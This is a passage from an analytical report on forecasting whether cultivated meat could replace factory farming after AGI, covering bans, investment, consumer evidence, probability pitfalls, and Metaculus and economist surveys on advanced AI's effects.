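Customers can still buy only a handful of cultivated meat products. Singapore allowed the first sales in 2020, and the United States followed in 2023. Aleph Farms plans to serve its cultivated steak in Singapore restaurants in 2027 (Chakraborty, 2026, *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*). The European Union has approved no cultivated meat so far. Britain has agreed to align many of its food rules with the EU's, but it will keep making its own safety assessments of cultivated meat (Astley, 2026, *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation*).

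More than 140 companies were working on cultivated meat, seafood or their ingredients at the end of 2025, according to FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026). No study has found that the meat harms people, but there is little long-term evidence. Its halal status, which could matter to about two billion people, is also unsettled. In May 2025 a leading authority on Islamic law approved the meat under conditions that producers do not yet meet.

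Eight US states, home to about 21.5% of Americans, ban the sale of cultivated meat. DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026) lists Florida, Alabama, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas, and Rethink Priorities adds South Dakota, whose ban is temporary. In Florida, selling cultivated meat is a crime, and restaurants that sell it can lose their permits, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida’s Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*. The producer Upside Foods argued that federal poultry law overrides Florida's ban. An appeals court disagreed in March 2026 and compared the ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal (2)* (2026).

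Italy and Hungary also have bans, and they could join other governments to keep cultivated meat out of the whole EU. At least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can together block an approval. Italy, France and Austria, which drafted a joint note of concern in 2024, have about 30%. Adding Hungary and Romania, whose senate has backed a ban, would bring the total just past 35%.

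Investors have mostly left. They put roughly $1 billion into cultivated meat companies in 2021 and $74 million in 2025.

### Where AI helps and where it hardly does

Rethink Priorities assessed whether AI could help with each of the industry's obstacles in the next five years, and found the most promise in the biology. A company may need to test thousands of recipes for growth medium. If it can afford only 100 experiments out of 1,000, AI can pick the 100 likely to be most informative. AI could also help engineers design better cell lines. Larger tanks are a problem because oxygen and heat spread through them unevenly, but a computer model can predict how cells will respond before anyone pays for a real test.

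Few companies have publicly reported using AI in these ways. The models need data on how cells behave, but these data are expensive to produce, and companies keep theirs secret.

Rethink Priorities found no sign that AI was yet helping with political bans, consumer attitudes or funding. It thinks AI probably won't do much about bans or funding within five years, and is unsure about consumer attitudes. If investors left because they doubted that anyone would be allowed to sell the meat or want to buy it, better laboratory work won't bring them back. AI companies also compete for the same money and took about half of the world's venture capital in 2025. AI could help somewhat more with regulatory approval. But even if it halved the time needed to prepare and review an application, Rethink Priorities guesses that it would save only six to 12 months of a two-and-a-half-year process.

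These judgements assume that neither AGI nor transformative AI arrives within five years, so they aren't forecasts of what happens afterwards. An AGI that ran its own laboratory could produce the missing data, and robots could build the tanks, but the amount of construction would still be enormous. According to an analysis cited by Rethink Priorities, supplying 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's present bioreactor capacity. At the same productivity, supplying half would take about 1,800 to 7,300 times the industry's present capacity. If capacity started at the drug industry's level and doubled every year, reaching that scale would take 11 to 13 years, although more productive cells would reduce that time.

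The approval system could also delay improvements that come from faster research. Regulators usually approve one product made in a specific way. A company whose AI finds a better recipe every month might have to apply again each time, or keep selling the old version.

After AGI, bans and attitudes would probably become the main obstacles to cultivated meat, unless AI also transformed politics and society, as Dickens expects in *The future will be weirder than that*.

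### The seven conditions

The forum post that sets seven conditions for AGI to solve cultivated meat also discusses what could help or hinder each one. The table lists the post's main reasons for hope and doubt.

| Condition | How AGI could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives cultivated meat priority and resources | If AGI is cheap, small groups can use it | A few owners of AGI may prefer other projects, including more efficient farms |
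| AGI solves the remaining science | It could run its own experiments | Whole cuts and very large tanks are still unsolved |
| Factories scale up affordably | It could design better plants and direct robots | The industry starts from almost nothing |
| Regulators move much faster or disappear | It could check safety data | Officials may insist on deciding, and fear blame |
| Governments reverse their bans | Success elsewhere would make bans more expensive | Farm lobbies may fight harder against a real threat |
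| Consumers accept and choose the product | It could improve taste and price | People may distrust food that arrives so suddenly |
| All of this happens together and soon enough | Many tasks could proceed at once | Richer people may buy more farmed meat in the meantime |

The list describes a quick and complete success, so it is too strict for some forecasts. Slow regulators delay a product without necessarily stopping it, and cultivated meat could win most of the market even if some bans remained. If everyone ate the same amount of meat, and the 21.5% of Americans who live in states with bans never ate cultivated meat, it would need about 64% of the market in the other states to reach half of the national total. Bans in a few states would therefore make that share harder to reach but could not prevent it.

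### Why the critic said 40%

The critic expects the advances that make cultivated meat possible to make animal farming cheaper too. Robots could build and run barns, and AI that can work out how to grow cells in tanks could also help breeders produce healthier livestock. The food company Cargill already uses cameras and software to spot meat that its workers have left on the bone. The critic expects both kinds of meat to eventually cost little more than the crops used to produce them.

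At that point, the critic thinks price will hardly matter. A millionaire who could buy a year's worth of farmed meat for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25 would choose the one they liked more. In Bentham's Bulldog's survey figures, only about 13% of people say they would prefer cultivated meat, and many shoppers want food that seems natural. The critic therefore sees no evidence that most people would switch.

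The prediction about costs is open to question, because animals waste much of their feed. In a discussion below *Cultivating hope*, its author estimates how much protein is lost in raising a chicken. A chicken eats about 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram it weighs, and about 20% of that feed is protein, or 0.4 kilograms. Each kilogram of chicken yields roughly 0.65 kilograms of meat, also about 20% protein, or 0.13 kilograms. Only about a third of the protein in the feed therefore ends up in the meat. If cells in a tank turned all the protein they were fed into meat, cultivated chicken might eventually cost a third as much as farmed chicken.

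Friedrich agreed with this calculation, but it gives a lower limit that producers may never reach, because cells also burn nutrients and someone has to turn soybeans into a sterile liquid. The advantage should be larger for beef, since cattle convert feed much less efficiently, and smaller for shrimp. Still, the critic may be wrong to expect the two costs to end up so close. The conclusion could hold even so, because cutting a trivial price by two-thirds saves very little.

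*Cultivating hope* also finds that cultivated meat gains a little if people become much richer. This is compatible with the critic's argument, which assumes a different price. In the calculation, cultivated meat is usually more expensive than farmed meat, and richer shoppers mind the extra cost less. If it became cheaper than farmed meat, the same rise in income would weaken its main advantage. The effect of wealth therefore depends on whether people get rich before or after the price falls below that of farmed meat.

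In the same model, cultivated meat could win double-digit shares of the beef and seafood markets but would struggle against pork and especially chicken, because farmers produce them so cheaply. Chicken and pork account for about 70% of the world's meat by weight, excluding fish, so cultivated meat can't supply most of it without taking a large share from at least one of them. The number of animals spared depends even more on which meat is replaced, since a tonne of beef comes from about four cattle and a tonne of chicken from more than 500 birds. The model's ranking of these markets relies on today's prices, which robots could change a great deal.

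### Why Bentham's Bulldog said 70%, and why others are surer

Bentham's Bulldog expects cultivated meat to be identical to ordinary meat at the cellular level, with the same taste and texture. The essay also argues that people tend to trust a technology more once it exists. Few people saw much use for a computer before computers existed, and now almost everyone has one. Surveys about a food that hardly anyone has eaten may therefore understate its prospects. The essay does not derive the 70% from these points, and it also lists reasons for doubt, such as the bans and the disgust some people feel.

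The comparison with computers is weak because computers could do things that nothing else could, whereas a perfect copy of chicken gives shoppers something they already have. One reader of the essay suggested a better reason for optimism, which is that chefs could design meat that no animal could grow, with different fats or muscle fibres running in unusual directions. If people came to prefer such meat, they would buy more of it as they grew richer, and its sales would no longer depend on a low price.

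The essay's view of moral progress also supports only moderate confidence. It accepts the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, since the trade was profitable and growing when campaigners ended it. Societies can therefore give up a profitable practice, but someone has to persuade them. Lewis Bollard's *What could AI mean for animals?* looks at the track record of technological change and is pessimistic about the near term but a bit more optimistic about the longer run.

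Some people who follow AI closely are almost certain that factory farming will end. One commenter on the essay gave it only about a 1% chance of spreading through space in a meaningful way. The commenter argued that making whole planets habitable for people who eat meat would waste matter and energy that an advanced civilisation could put to much better use. The commenter also thought it would be strange for such a civilisation to redesign farming for other planets but keep the conscious, suffering animals.

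This argument is good for distant planets but weaker for Earth, where the farms already exist. Inefficiency alone also doesn't make people give up meat. By Friedrich's figures, a chicken eats nine calories of feed for every calorie of meat it provides, and shoppers could already avoid that waste by eating soybeans instead. The critic replied that what counts as efficient depends on what people value, and that many people value tradition. Near certainty would be easier to defend if hardly any human consumers remained.

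### Could producers make the switch?

One commenter on the critic's post suggested that producers, rather than shoppers, might decide whether cultivated meat is adopted. A company that grew meat in tanks would not have to run slaughterhouses or worry about bird flu. Another forum commenter argued that the largest meat companies have little of their own money invested in farms and could use patents to keep out competitors. In the discussion below *Cultivating hope*, Friedrich expects much industrial meat to come from tanks once it matches conventional meat on price and taste, with today's meat companies persuading their customers to accept the change.

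There is some evidence for this. Tyson and Cargill, two of the biggest American meat companies, have both invested in Upside Foods. Manufacturers have also changed recipes without having to persuade consumers, as when American cola makers replaced sugar with corn syrup. Meat would be easiest to replace this way in nuggets, sausages and canteen meals, because the customer rarely sees the original cut. A company could also lower the cost by blending cultivated cells with plant ingredients. If the cells cost $25 a kilogram and the plants $3, a half-and-half mixture would cost $14 a kilogram.

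However, labels would make a quiet switch difficult. In 2026 the EU barred producers from using words such as "chicken" and "beef" for cultivated meat. Meat companies would also have to abandon working slaughterhouses, and AI might reduce disease on ordinary farms. Farmers would have more to lose than the companies that buy their animals, so they might keep lobbying for bans even after those companies had changed sides.

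Governments might push the switch to reduce their dependence on imported food. In the same discussion, Friedrich points to China, where the share of food produced domestically fell from 94% to 66% between 2000 and 2020 as people ate more meat. Eight of the 20 most active holders of recent cultivated meat patents are Chinese, and most of those eight are public universities. A government worried about imports could pay for factories long before shoppers wanted the product, but it would still have to decide what to do if they didn't buy it.

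### What people say and what they choose

Nearly all the evidence about demand comes from stated choices, in which people say what they would do. Observed choices, in which they spend their own money or eat a real meal, are much rarer. The difference can be large. Rethink Priorities describes a 2019 study by Brachem and colleagues in which 59% of the meals people chose hypothetically contained no meat, compared with 36% of actual sales. The study did not include cultivated meat, but a similar gap would mean that surveys overstate demand for it.

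Tasting experiments suggest that the idea of cultivated meat doesn't always put people off. In 2020 Rolland and colleagues gave people two ordinary burgers and told them that one was cultivated. The tasters rated the supposedly cultivated burger higher, though the researchers had served it in smaller pieces, which may have made it seem rare and special. The experiment didn't test real cultivated meat, and people who volunteer to taste it may be more adventurous than most.

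The closest thing to evidence from a real market comes from Singapore, where researchers surveyed 100 people who had bought a cultivated chicken product. Their willingness to eat it again averaged 4.41 out of 5. But customers had to register in advance, so the sample left out almost everyone who was indifferent or hostile. The survey also didn't measure whether buyers ate cultivated chicken instead of farmed chicken or in addition to it.

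Among surveyed Americans who said they were unlikely to try cultivated meat, 37% said this was because they preferred ordinary meat, 36% because they thought cultivated meat wasn't natural, 26% because they wanted to help farmers and 25% because they expected to dislike the taste or texture. Better recipes would directly address only some of these objections. Another study looked for people who rejected plant-based meat but would accept cultivated meat. About 9% said they would buy it and another 9% said they might, so the new audience may be fairly small.

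This evidence gives little support for a confident forecast in either direction. People dislike the idea in surveys, but those who have chosen to eat the product seem to enjoy it. The forecast depends most on how much cultivated meat ordinary shoppers would buy if it were as familiar, cheap and easy to find as conventional meat, and researchers have yet to measure this.

### The trap in multiplying steps

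A long list of conditions can make almost any outcome look unlikely. The forum post gives an example with a 95% chance that AGI solves the science, 85% for affordable manufacturing, 50% for faster regulators, 40% for weaker political opposition and 70% for consumer acceptance. Multiplying these gives about 11%. According to the post, the numbers are only examples and treating the steps as independent is imperfect.

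Steps are independent if learning the result of one doesn't change a forecaster's estimate for the others. Seven independent steps with an 80% chance each all succeed only 21% of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, that chance rises to 80%. The combined chance can never be higher than that of the least likely step, so the maximum in the post's example is 40%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes because some causes affect several steps at once. Suppose there is a 70% chance that cultivated meat turns out to be cheap and delicious, in which case each of the seven conditions has a 95% chance. If it turns out expensive or bland, each has only a 45% chance. Every condition still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%. But the chance that all seven hold is now

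0.7 × 0.95⁷ + 0.3 × 0.45⁷ ≈ 49%,

more than twice the result for independent steps.

Success at one step can also make another harder. Farm lobbies may ignore cultivated meat while it is expensive but will fight it once it is cheap enough to threaten their members' income. If two steps each have an 80% chance of success and never fail in the same future, both succeed 60% of the time, slightly less than the 64% for independent steps. With five such steps, one would fail in every possible future, so in the worst case seven steps that each look likely might never all succeed.

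Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, they should ask how likely Florida is to repeal its ban if people in Georgia can already buy cheap cultivated chicken. They can also combine steps that share a cause, which leaves fewer numbers to guess.

Bans are also hard to predict because governments can pass and repeal them many times. Suppose a state without a ban has a 5% chance of passing one each year, and a state with a ban has a 10% chance of repealing it. A state with a ban today then has an 88% chance of repealing it at least once within 20 years. But it might pass another, and in the long run it would have a ban in force about a third of the time. The chance that the ban ends by 2050 is therefore different from the chance that the meat is legal in 2050. One forum commenter thought a ban that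 protected a dirtier and more expensive industry could not last for decades, which would mean a higher repeal rate than in this example.

### What would move the estimate

The most useful evidence would come from an ordinary supermarket that sold cultivated and farmed mince side by side at the same price. Researchers could follow households for a year to see whether they kept buying cultivated mince and whether they bought less farmed mince. Aleph Farms' restaurant launch in Singapore will be less informative, since people who order an unusual steak in a restaurant may never cook one at home.

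Suppose such a trial went well, and forecasters thought that result three times as likely if cultivated meat eventually wins as if it doesn't. The critic's estimate would rise from 40% to 67%, and the estimate from Bentham's Bulldog would rise from 70% to 88%. If the trial went badly and the evidence was equally strong the other way, the estimates would fall to 18% and 44%. One good experiment could therefore move either estimate by 18 to 27 percentage points, compared with the 30 points that now separate them.

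Political decisions will provide evidence sooner. Indiana's ban expires on 30 June 2027, and legislators will have to decide whether to renew it. If several states let their bans lapse while cultivated meat is still expensive, opposition is probably weaker than it looks. A vote by EU governments to block the first approved product would suggest the opposite, especially if their own scientists had found it safe.

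Progress on chicken would matter more than progress on salmon or foie gras, because cultivated meat would have to replace cheap meats to become the majority of meat. Forecasters should also watch whether large meat companies build their own cultivated meat factories, which would be a much bigger commitment than a small stake in a start-up. They should change the second estimate very little if another company announces that it has made its growth medium cheaper, because anyone who expects transformative AI already expects the medium to become cheap.

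## Forecasts made on the condition of advanced AI

The 70% and 40% figures for cultivated meat are two people's judgements about one product. Larger groups have forecast other technologies, and the whole economy, on the assumption that AI becomes extremely capable. Their figures are easy to misread because some questions are about whether a technology will exist and others are about how much people will use it.

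### Five years after AGI

Anyone can post forecasts on the website Metaculus, which combines them into one figure for each question. Its series *Five Years After AGI*, opened in July 2024, has 33 questions about the world five years after someone develops AGI. Most of them assume that AGI does not cause human extinction. The site's main question about when AGI will arrive defines it as a single system that can, among other things, pass for a human in a two-hour conversation and assemble a complicated model car. In October 2026 the median forecast for its arrival was November 2030, so "five years after AGI" would mean late 2035.

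| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters | What the question is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading has happened | 4.5% (October 2026) | 85 | Existence |
| A Dyson swarm is under construction | 0.3% (November 2025) | 46 | The start of deployment |
| Radical life extension is widely available | 65% (November 2025) | 88 | Supply |
| Fusion provides over 10% of the world's energy | 20% (November 2025) | 66 | Use |
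| Animals slaughtered in factory farms | 84.7 billion (March 2025) | 20 | Use of a rival product |
| Deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people | 70.7 (October 2026) | 14 | Results of use |

A Dyson swarm would be a vast number of satellites collecting sunlight around the Sun. The 0.3% forecast for *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) combines doubts about whether engineers could start building one in time with doubts about whether anyone would want to. The same Metaculus user wrote *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), which a single successful upload might settle. The forecast for that question was 1% in November 2025 and later rose to 4.5%.

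Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's energy?* (2024) is a much more demanding question. Metaculus forecasters expect the world to use about 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year by then, more than twice as much as now. Supplying a tenth of that would take about 4,800 large power stations running continuously, while the world today has roughly 440 nuclear reactors. Yet the forecast rose from 12% in early 2025 to 20% that November. Either some forecasters expect construction as fast as in Forethought's industrial explosion, or they answered the easier question of whether fusion will work.

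In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?* (2024), a treatment that every clinic offered could count as "widely available" even if few people took it. The free insulation that most Michigan households ignored was available in this sense, though a drug that slowed ageing would surely be more popular than having builders in the house. The answer also depends on what evidence Metaculus will accept, because nobody could confirm a doubled lifespan within a few years, as Amodei noted about his own forecast.

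Forecasts about use are more sober. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, how many animals will be slaughtered in factory farms?* (2024) had a median of 84.7 billion. Bentham's Bulldog's count of 1.4 billion animals a week comes to about 73 billion a year, so the typical forecaster apparently expected no fall. The two counts may not cover the same animals, however. Metaculus' median population forecast of 8.79 billion and its forecast death rate imply about six million deaths a year from infectious disease. Forecasters can believe this and still expect radical life extension to be available, if they think new medicine will reach some people long before others.

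These forecasts come from small groups of volunteers and can change a lot. Metaculus's forecast for life extension rose from 35% in January 2025, with 49 forecasters, to 65% ten months later, with 88. The change could reflect progress in AI or just the newcomers' opinions. In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the organiser of the series recommended deferring to Metaculus on short-term geopolitical questions, but examining forecasters' reasoning before giving some long-term forecasts much weight.

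### What economists expect from very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. It described three possible levels of AI in 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the "slow" scenario and an effective collaborator in the "moderate" one. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, researchers' AI systems finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

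The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay actual use. They counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. Respondents therefore forecast what would happen once AI was developed and affordable, which is close to the second factor in the two-factor rule.

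The table gives the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The middle column reflects their views on all possible rates of AI progress.

| | Recent level | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
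| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Growth of 3.5% a year would be high for the modern United States but not unprecedented. People who work on AI expected 5.3% in the same scenario, and no group came near the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed. The economists were also very unsure. Their typical 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They most often cited slow diffusion as their reason for caution, followed by mentions of an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past trends, because the survey displayed those trends prominently.

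The survey's closest thing to a forecast of adoption is the share of work hours in which workers would use AI. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the economists expected that share to be only 24.2% that year. Superforecasters were more cautious and expected 33% in 2050. The Harvard tracker's figure for August 2026 was 5.3%. Like today's surveys, the measure excludes work that AI agents do alone.

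### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

Two economists can expect different growth because they disagree about how good AI will become or about how it will affect growth. Suppose Anna gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance and expects growth of 3% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Ben gives it a 20% chance and expects 5% and 3%. Anna's overall forecast is 2.1% and Ben's is 3.4%. They disagree mostly about AI's effects, because Ben's forecast would fall only to 3.2% if he adopted Anna's probability, but to 2.2% if he adopted her growth forecasts for the two cases.

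Karger and colleagues did something similar for all the economists at once, using a standard formula:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Var(Y) is the variance, which measures how widely forecasts of an outcome Y are spread, E is an average, and S is the scenario. The first term is the average spread within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. The researchers then split each term into the uncertainty each economist expressed and the differences between economists. This gives four shares of the total variance, shown here for 2050.

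| Source of the spread | Economic growth | Adults working or looking for work |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Differences between economists about outcomes within a scenario | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Differences between economists about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from people being unsure of their own forecasts. At least 98% of the part that comes from disagreement is about what happens within a scenario. By contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about the future pace of AI.

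The calculation probably exaggerates the result. Respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for the future overall, so the researchers had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Disagreement about which of those two is more likely therefore counts as disagreement about effects. The middle half of economists put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. But this explains little of the spread in growth forecasts for 2030. The median forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so moving 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate adds only about a quarter of a point to expected growth, while the middle half of the economists' overall forecasts covered a full point.

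The result for 2050 is weaker because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2045, and the method would count that as disagreement about AI's effects. This may partly explain why differences within scenarios account for 11.6% of the spread in labour force forecasts for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. Respondents could also have pictured different versions of the same scenario. Karger and colleagues think this had little influence, because those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

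### How much of the rapid scenario has already happened

By late 2026, AI matched different scenarios in different fields. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and in the moderate one it can do almost all five-day jobs. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Those tasks have checkable answers, and freelance work is less clear-cut, but on this evidence AI had passed the slow scenario's level for software about four years early.

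In mathematics, AI already resembles the rapid scenario, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Robotics is far behind. The rapid scenario needs robots that can work in homes and factories anywhere in the world, but Epoch AI's figures imply that manufacturers build fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots a year.

Economists gave the rapid scenario an average chance of 14%, and that figure may already be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts about once a month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round, held from 20 April to 11 May, in which participants forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the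 round closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, twice the record at the start of the round.

Yet forecasts of economic effects don't seem to change much when people expect faster AI progress. Panel members who answered in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. Knowing that an expert now expects advanced AI sooner may therefore help little in predicting adoption.

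### Cures that already exist

The panel's tenth round of questions, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023.

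In their written explanations, many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term. They blamed poverty and inadequate health systems. Doctors can already cure most tuberculosis, control HIV with daily pills and treat malaria, yet millions of people still die of these diseases. Several forecasters thought AI might help by making people less poor. That is plausible, because in the Kenyan bednet experiment most women did not buy a net when it cost 60 cents.

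The experts expect poorer countries to gain less from AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% over the past two decades. Emerging and developing economies would grow by close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so that poorer ones could no longer develop through it as they usually have. The people who most need existing medicines might then wait longest for the income to buy them.

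The panel's forecast for American life expectancy contrasts with the 65% on Metaculus. Life expectancy is now 79 years, and the median expert expects it to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. If most Americans used a treatment that radically extended life, the figure for 2100 should be well above 95. The two groups may disagree about the science, but both could be right if such a treatment arrives soon after AGI and many people can't afford it, don't trust it or start taking it too late.

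### Conditions that mean different things

When "after AGI" begins depends on the definition. The eighth round of the panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the panel would have to agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050. Metaculus uses a different definition, and its median is about two decades earlier. A forecast for five years after AGI is therefore for about the mid-2030s on Metaculus' definition and the mid-2050s on the panel's. By the mid-2050s, ordinary progress might have produced the technology anyway.

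The experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%, so 2050 should not be read as the year by which AGI is as likely as not. The definition of AGI is also easy to confuse. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary describes the test as beating the top human performance, which is much harder than beating nine professionals out of ten.

The panel's organisers asked experts what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, points out that the organisers' report wrongly presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress.

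The average share of the panel that experts expect to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability that "rapid" wins. If every expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% will choose "moderate", the average answer is 23%, but every expert expects "rapid" to lose. If every expert instead sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, the average answer is still 23%, but it is now also the probability that "rapid" wins. The average alone doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind.

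The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match.

If AI in 2030 is far beyond anything in the rapid scenario, that scenario is still the best match of the three. The economists' 3.5% growth forecast therefore covers both AI that only just fits the description and superintelligence, so a reader can't tell what they would expect from superintelligence alone. Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme views.

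### Forecasts that nobody can score

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn over time whose predictions about AI and the economy are most accurate. It will be able to score the overall forecasts, but the world in 2030 will match only one of the three scenarios, so the forecasts for the other two can never be tested. The forecasts for the rapid scenario matter most for life after transformative AI, and by the economists' own estimate, there is an 86% chance that they can never be scored.

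Metaculus' questions each have a single condition, but forecasters still have to wait for the results. The site scheduled most of the questions to close in January 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by January 2031 for five years to pass before then. That is only slightly more likely than not, according to the site's median forecast. Metaculus can extend the deadline, but nobody can learn which forecasts were wrong until AGI arrives, and forecasters have little reason to return and update theirs.

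The question about human extinction has a more unusual scoring problem. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The organiser of the series put the risk of a catastrophe from AI at around 60%, though not necessarily within five years. A forecaster who shared that view could not earn points for correctly predicting extinction, because no one would be left to score the question.

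### When the condition isn't the cause

Forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress can differ even if AI has no effect on the outcome being forecast. Suppose that the economy grows by 3% a year in peacetime and 1% during a major war, regardless of AI. War would also slow AI progress by disrupting the supply of chips, so suppose it occurs in 10% of the futures with rapid progress and 40% of those with slow progress. Expected growth is then 2.8% in the rapid futures and 2.2% in the slow ones, and the 0.6-point gap is due entirely to the difference in how often war occurs.

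Karger and colleagues report that economists expect 55.0% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 59.2% in the slow one. The gap is equivalent to about 11 million people, but the researchers caution that rapid and slow futures probably differ in more than their AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* likewise says that such scenarios only "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

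Which factors a forecast should include depends on its purpose. A forecast of how much cultivated meat people will eat if AGI arrives should include everything that tends to accompany AGI, such as peace or great wealth. But a government deciding whether to speed up AI needs to know what AI itself would change.

Some questions specify a cause as well as an outcome. By October 2024, seven people had answered Metaculus' *Will AGI-caused economic growth lead to lab-grown meat pushing out factory farming?* (2024), and their median was 30%. That is close to the critic's overall 32%, but the two forecasts are of different things. If governments closed factory farms after a pandemic and cultivated meat filled the gap, factory farming would have ended for a reason other than economic growth, and someone would have to decide how to interpret the question.

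### Questions with earlier answers

Forecasters can avoid some of the wait for a distant outcome by finding earlier events that would change their estimates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to human extinction caused by AI before 2100. It interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that would greatly change their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. A conditional tree arranges such events in branches, with a new estimate at the end of each. The interviews produced 75 questions with clear rules for settling them.

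Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used the answers to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is high only when an event is both reasonably likely and important. Suppose a forecaster gives some technology a 40% chance of widespread adoption. An event with a 50% chance of happening would move the estimate to 55% if it happened and 25% if it didn't, so the expected movement is 15 points. A second event would raise the estimate to 95% but has only a 1% chance of happening. If it didn't happen, the estimate would fall by about half a point, so the expected movement is only about one point.

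Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Popular questions tend to be interesting in themselves, but knowing the answer to one of them, whether anyone will emulate a human brain, would have changed the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk very little. The more useful questions about adoption may be less exciting, such as whether Indiana renews its ban on cultivated meat.

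The evidence for the method is thin, since it comes from eight people making quick judgements about a very unlikely event. The method also took a lot of work, including more than 20 long interviews. The value of each question depends on how forecasters say they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would, once the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

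## How earlier technology forecasts fared

Many technology forecasts made between the 1960s and the 1990s can now be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts about life after AGI. If past forecasters were wrong mainly about what engineers could build, rather than what people would use, their record is only a weak reason to doubt that people will adopt what AI invents.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

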